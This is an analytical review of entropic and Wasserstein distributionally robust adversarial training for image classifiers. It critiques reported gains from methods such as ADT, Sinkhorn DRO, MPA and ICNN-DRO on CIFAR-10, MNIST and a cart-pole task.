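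TRADES (Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trains on the clean loss plus $\beta$ times the largest KL divergence between the model's predictions on the clean and perturbed image. This divergence compares label probabilities and is unrelated to the adversary's entropy. Dong and colleagues kept the TRADES loss but replaced the worst perturbation with a distribution over perturbations. This gave gains of 1 to 3 points, which shows that the method also works with another loss.

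### How far to trust the ADT gains

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, has become the usual test of such claims. It combines two self-tuning versions of PGD, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which changes patches of the image at random and uses no gradients. On two of the models in ADT's comparison, the six older attacks together were nearly as strong as AutoAttack. They left the network released by Mądry and colleagues with 44.9% accuracy and feature scattering with 37.4%, while Croce and Hein measured 44.0% and 36.6%. ADT also did better under attacks that only query the model, by 56.3% to 54.4% in the strongest setting, so its lead probably does not come from gradients that mislead PGD.

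Chance is harder to rule out. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.5 points. Both models are tested on the same images, so the error in their difference is smaller than it would be with separate test sets, but accuracy also varies between training runs of the same method. Dong and colleagues report one accuracy per model and don't report this variation. A lead of 2.3 points that recurs on three datasets is unlikely to be luck, but a lead of 0.8 points might be.

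Extra computation does not explain the gain. The amortised version took roughly half as long as PGD training, even though its generator also needs the loss gradients at the clean image and at a single-step attack, and it still beat the weaker baseline by 1.8 points. Fitting the squashed Gaussian took about five times as long as PGD training, which would be a serious objection if there were no faster version.

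### Entropy or diverse examples

Dong and colleagues varied the entropy weight, which is the temperature $\eta$, from 0 to 1 in the amortised version. A larger weight encourages the distribution over perturbations to spread out. Robustness improved as the weight rose from zero, then fell when it became too large. They used 0.01 in their main experiments.

At that temperature, $\eta=0.01$, an exact Gibbs distribution could be a weak attack. For a linear loss on 3,072 pixel values with equal gradients and a largest possible rise of 3 nats, the mean perturbation of each pixel is only about 3% of the radius, and the expected loss rises by 0.1 nats. The fitted distributions were much stronger attacks. With 20 steps and ten draws per step, they cut the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 49.97%, compared with 50.03% for 20-step PGD.

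The optimiser helps to explain this strength. Dong and colleagues used Adam, a standard gradient method, with both of its averaging parameters set to zero. Each step then has a fixed length and follows only the sign of the gradient, as in PGD. If a pixel's mean starts at zero and its gradient keeps the same sign, seven steps of 0.3 bring the mean to 2.1, and the squashing function places the pixel at 97% of the radius. The entropy term can change this path only where it is strong enough to reverse the gradient's sign.

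Samples from the fitted distributions were also more diverse than PGD examples from random restarts, with an average $\ell_2$ distance between samples of 1.95 compared with 1.56. The uniform distribution on the ball has the highest entropy, but two draws from it would be only about 1.42 apart on average. Points gathered near opposite faces of the ball are further apart than uniform points, so the larger distance is evidence of varied, strong attacks rather than high entropy.

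The implicit version can represent many more distributions than a squashed Gaussian, yet it was no more robust. If the gains came from approximating the Gibbs distribution more closely, a richer family should have helped, provided that training could make use of it. The gains more likely came from the variety among strong adversarial examples. One could test this directly by training on the average loss over several PGD restarts, with no entropy term and the same number of gradient evaluations.

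Jagatap and colleagues reported that their Langevin method, ATENT, was competitive with or better than several leading defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In 2021, Robey and colleagues claimed that DALE achieved state-of-the-art results on the same two datasets, with a milder trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Both samplers behave much like PGD, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of entropy.

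### Gains at a temperature close to noise averaging

Wang and colleagues tested their softmax-reweighting method at a much higher temperature, on three MNIST-type datasets with $\rho=0.45$ and $\eta=0.9$. They report that it outperforms heuristics based on a linear approximation of the loss when perturbations are moderately large. But the adversary should do little more than add random noise at this temperature, according to the dimension calculation.

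The result is compatible with the prediction if the defences used for comparison are weak. A linear approximation at the clean image is least reliable at a large radius, where single-step training also overfits to its own attack. A radius of 0.45 is extreme in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. An attacker can raise black pixels to 0.45 and lower white ones to 0.55, which leaves a tenth of the original contrast. Min-max training has to fit images attacked this way, while the digits used in noise training remain recognisable.

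Noise averaging also gives some real protection. Uniform noise of this size has a standard deviation of 0.26 along any direction in image space. A linear classifier that tolerates noise of three standard deviations therefore withstands any $\ell_2$ attack of length up to 0.78. If its weights are equal in size across the 784 pixels, it also withstands an $\ell_\infty$ attack of up to $0.78/28\approx0.028$ per pixel. This margin is enough to beat an undefended network on small attacks, but it is only a sixteenth of the training radius.

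The adversary may also have a larger effect at the start of training than at the end. In the linear example with equal gradients, random noise changes the loss with a standard deviation of $R/48.5$, where $R$ is the largest possible rise. The softmax weights become clearly unequal once this standard deviation is close to the temperature, which at $\eta=0.9$ requires an $R$ of about 44 nats. An undefended network's loss may be steep enough to rise that much within a radius of 0.45. As training flattens the loss, the weights become more equal and the method turns into averaging over random noise.

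Robey and colleagues found on MNIST that training on random perturbations gives far less protection against PGD than PGD training does. Comparing Wang and colleagues' method with plain training on uniform noise, at the same radius and with the same number of draws, would isolate the contribution of the Gibbs weights.

### Sinkhorn training on small networks

In 2025, Wang tested the single-loop Langevin algorithm for Sinkhorn DRO on a small network with three convolutional layers, using a projected gradient attack with an $\ell_2$ limit. The baseline was Sinha and colleagues' Wasserstein DRO method, without entropy regularisation. Wang tuned both methods to the same limit on the average perturbation during training.

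On MNIST, Sinkhorn training had lower error than the baseline at every attack size. The entropy parameter $\varepsilon=0.1$ gave the best results against small attacks and $\varepsilon=1$ against larger ones. On CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon=0.01$ already improved on the baseline, but $\varepsilon=1$ reduced clean accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

Reference noise with $\varepsilon=1$ has a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, equal to the full range from black to white. A classifier can still separate MNIST digits by combining evidence from many pixels, because two digits typically lie about ten apart in the $\ell_2$ norm, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 1 along any single direction. The classes of CIFAR-10 differ in finer details, which the noise hides. The best value of $\varepsilon$ therefore depends on the dataset as well as on the strength of the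 attack.

This experiment suggests that the method works better with entropy regularisation than without it. It does not compare either version with PGD training, and because the network is small, the error rates are a poor guide to how larger models would perform.

### An adversary that avoids wasted movement

In September 2026, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, compared entropic methods, PGD training and two new methods on the same network. Their starting point is Wasserstein DRO with a fixed penalty. The adversary chooses a map $T$ that sends each training input $x$ to a perturbed input, and it maximises the average of

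$$f(T(x))-\lambda\|T(x)-x\|_2^2.$$

If two inputs can exchange their perturbed versions and reduce the total squared distance, the exchange lowers the adversary's transport penalty. The average loss doesn't change, because the perturbed points stay the same. An optimal map therefore allows no such improvement, either by a swap between two inputs or by a longer cycle of exchanges, a property called cyclical monotonicity. The Monge gap is the average squared distance under $T$ minus the lowest average that any pairing of the same points could achieve. An adversary falls short of its best value by at least $\lambda$ times the Monge gap.

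Ordinary gradient ascent moves each input separately, so it can move the inputs farther than necessary to reach the same set of endpoints. In a two-dimensional example where the loss has two hills, ascent from $(-1,1)$ ends on the right-hand hill at $(2.17,1.98)$, and ascent from $(1,-1)$ ends on the left-hand one at $(-3.96,-2.00)$. Swapping the two endpoints reduces the total squared distance from 36.6 to 28.0. This cannot happen in one dimension if the steps are small enough, because the paths cannot cross.

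Multi-start particle ascent (MPA) removes the waste by sharing results within a batch:

1. Run gradient ascent on the penalised loss from every input.
2. Let each input adopt whichever perturbed point in the batch gives it the highest penalised loss.
3. Repeat both steps for a few rounds and finish with another reassignment.

Sharing also gives each input many starting points for its search. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that if the data density is positive everywhere, MPA approaches the adversary's best value as the batch grows, for any $\lambda>0$. The stated result includes no convergence rate, and a batch of 256 images is far too small to cover a space of 3,072 dimensions.

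The other method, ICNN-DRO, trains one network to perturb every input. This input-convex neural network (ICNN) always computes a convex function of its input, because it uses positive weights between layers and convex, increasing activations. The adversary's map is the gradient of the network. A map is cyclically monotone exactly when it follows the gradient, or at kinks a subgradient, of a convex function, so the adversary's map is cyclically monotone and its Monge gap is zero by construction.

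### Results on CIFAR-10

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, then trained it for 50 more epochs with each method. They attacked it within an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. The entropic baselines are Sinkhorn DRO and WFR, a method by Zusen Xu and Jia-Jie Zhu that moves interacting particles towards the Gibbs distribution and is named for its Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao geometry.

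| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.12% | 14.76% | 0.20% | – |
| PGD training | 90.05% | 53.37% | 50.26% | 659 |
| Particle ascent, no sharing | 90.08% | 52.41% | 48.86% | 1,320 |
| Sinkhorn DRO | 90.00% | 53.12% | 49.61% | 6,241 |
| WFR | 91.03% | 53.28% | 50.37% | 6,396 |
| Unconstrained network as adversary | 89.46% | 50.34% | 44.27% | 11,051 |
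| MPA | 91.39% | 55.31% | 54.47% | 3,612 |
| ICNN-DRO | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% | 4,037 |

The important comparison for the entropy penalty is between the entropic methods and PGD training. Under AutoAttack, Sinkhorn DRO scored 0.7 points lower than PGD training and WFR scored 0.1 points higher, but both took more than nine times as long. They scored 0.8 and 1.5 points higher, respectively, than particle ascent, their counterpart without entropy. WFR's clean accuracy was also 1 point higher than that of PGD training.

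The entropic methods may have had unsuitable settings. With $\lambda=30$ and an entropy parameter of 0.05, the usual Sinkhorn definition gives a temperature of 1.5. The reference noise then has a typical length of about 8.8, compared with an attack radius of 0.5, so a lower temperature might have worked better. The sampler also took only 20 steps.

The two new methods also outperformed the robust baselines on new photographs of the same ten classes and on images with noise, blur or simulated weather. Ordinary training still outperformed all of them on the new photographs. On the distorted images, averaged over five levels of severity, MPA reached 83.2%, ICNN-DRO 82.8%, ordinary training 81.9% and PGD training 79.9%.

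### A weak baseline

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, lists a stronger PGD-trained network of similar size for the same dataset, norm and radius. Rice, Wong and Kolter trained this network, a PreActResNet-18, in 2020 with ordinary PGD training and early stopping. It has 88.7% clean accuracy and 67.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure is 17 points above the PGD baseline of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues and 10 points above ICNN-DRO.

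Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say that they did not aim for a state-of-the-art pipeline, but the gap affects how their ranking should be interpreted. A training attack that failed to use its full radius would be expected to produce high clean accuracy and low robustness. This is a plausible cause here, because their step-size rule starts from a very small step and runs for only 20 steps. A method can rank first in such a comparison because it works better with the optimiser settings, even if its adversary is no better than well-tuned PGD.

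ICNN-DRO's accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack differs by only 0.4 points, which is good evidence that its robustness is real at the reported level, but not that cyclical monotonicity is the reason. The runs used a fixed seed, and the accuracy table has no error bars.

### Why cyclical monotonicity cannot explain the image results

On images, the waste that the theory describes is negligible. Suppose that no perturbation is longer than $r$, and that any two training images are more than $2r$ apart. If a cycle of images exchanged their perturbed versions, the total squared distance would change by at least

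$$\sum_i D_i(D_i-2r),$$

where $D_i$ is the distance between each image and the one it exchanges with. Every term is positive, so the original pairing is already the cheapest and the Monge gap is exactly zero. PGD training has $r=0.5$, and two CIFAR-10 photographs are typically more than 10 apart.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report a positive gap of 0.0008 for both PGD training and particle ascent, but note that this estimate is an upper bound. Even if the estimate were exact, multiplying it by $\lambda=30$ gives a guaranteed loss to the adversary of only 0.024 nats. Removing so small a loss could hardly raise robust accuracy by several points.

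Sharing within a batch is just as unlikely to matter. If an image adopted the perturbed version of another image 10 units away, the penalty would be $30\times10^2=3{,}000$ nats, far more than any plausible gain in cross-entropy. Every image therefore keeps its own perturbation, except among near-duplicates, and MPA reduces to plain particle ascent with different settings. It used 30 ascent steps instead of 20, and a constant step size instead of an adaptive one. The stated step size of 0.1 cannot apply to the update as published, because at $\lambda=30$ the penalty alone would multiply any displacement by $-5$ at each step. The code presumably scales the step, and that scaling could account for much of the difference.

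Labels are a further problem, because exchanging perturbed inputs leaves the average loss unchanged only if the examples have the same label. For example, suppose a classifier of a single number $x$ predicts the positive class when $x>0$, with logistic loss and $\lambda=1$. If a positive example is at 0.1 and a negative one is at $-0.1$, the best adversary moves the positive example to about $-0.17$ and the negative one to about $0.17$, so they cross. A cyclically monotone map of $x$ alone cannot make them cross.

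The ICNN used on CIFAR-10 takes only the image as input, not its label, since its parameter count rises by 3,072 for each extra unit of rank in its quadratic term, which is exactly the number of pixel values in an image. This constraint therefore rules out some of the best attacks on a classifier. In a separate test, a network trained with ICNN-DRO still classified 74.3% of images correctly after its own ICNN adversary had perturbed them, which suggests that this adversary is weaker than PGD.

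Results from the same study suggest that capacity matters most. With rank 16 in the quadratic term, ICNN-DRO reached only 47.6% under PGD, below ordinary PGD training. It reached 53.2% with rank 64 and 58.1% with rank 512. All of these maps are cyclically monotone, but so is the identity map, which leaves the images unchanged and therefore amounts to non-adversarial training. The unconstrained network in the main comparison has the same depth and width but lacks the quadratic term, so its lower score can't be attributed to the missing constraint alone.

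### A control task where sharing does help

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also trained controllers to balance a pole on a moving cart. The adversary changed the pole's mass and length within fixed ranges. They ran each controller 1,000 times, for up to 1,000 steps per run, and also tested it in harder conditions outside those ranges. The table gives the average number of steps before failure at $\lambda=1$.

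| Training method | Training conditions | Heavier pole | Stronger gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 186 | 179 | 158 |
| Robust optimisation within a radius | 345 | 286 | 244 |
| Particle ascent | 342 | 279 | 238 |
| Sinkhorn DRO | 246 | 216 | 183 |
| WFR | 435 | 338 | 287 |
| MPA | 570 | 426 | 340 |
| ICNN-DRO | 829 | 725 | 473 |

Among the entropic methods, WFR beat the standard robust baseline by a wide margin, while Sinkhorn DRO fell well behind it. Both target a Gibbs distribution, so the result depends heavily on how a method samples. In this task, Sinkhorn DRO used importance weights with a multilevel Monte Carlo estimator.

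Sharing is useful here because the adversary controls only two numbers, mass and length. After rescaling, crossing the whole box adds a penalty of at most 2, while the loss is a count of steps that runs into the hundreds. The penalty therefore hardly restrains the adversary, which can apply the most damaging mass and length found in the batch to any input. MPA's advantage over particle ascent thus comes from a better search for the worst conditions. A one-dimensional regression experiment, averaged over ten runs, supports this explanation, since MPA did better there even though particle ascent was already cyclically monotone.

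The control results also have weaknesses. The ordinary controller failed after 186 steps in the conditions it had trained on, which suggests that 100 epochs were too few and that faster learning explains part of the differences. The standard errors, at most about 9 steps, cover only repeated runs of a trained controller, so they leave out variation between training runs. That variation could easily explain the irregular results for particle ascent, which averaged 383, 255 and 342 steps at penalties of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

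### Scale and data

The large gains on RobustBench have come from other sources. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on network size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. By balancing these within a compute budget, they reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, about 3 points above the previous best. The network released by Mądry and colleagues reaches 44% under the same attack and radius. By comparison, ADT beat well-tuned PGD training by 0.8 points under a weaker attack.
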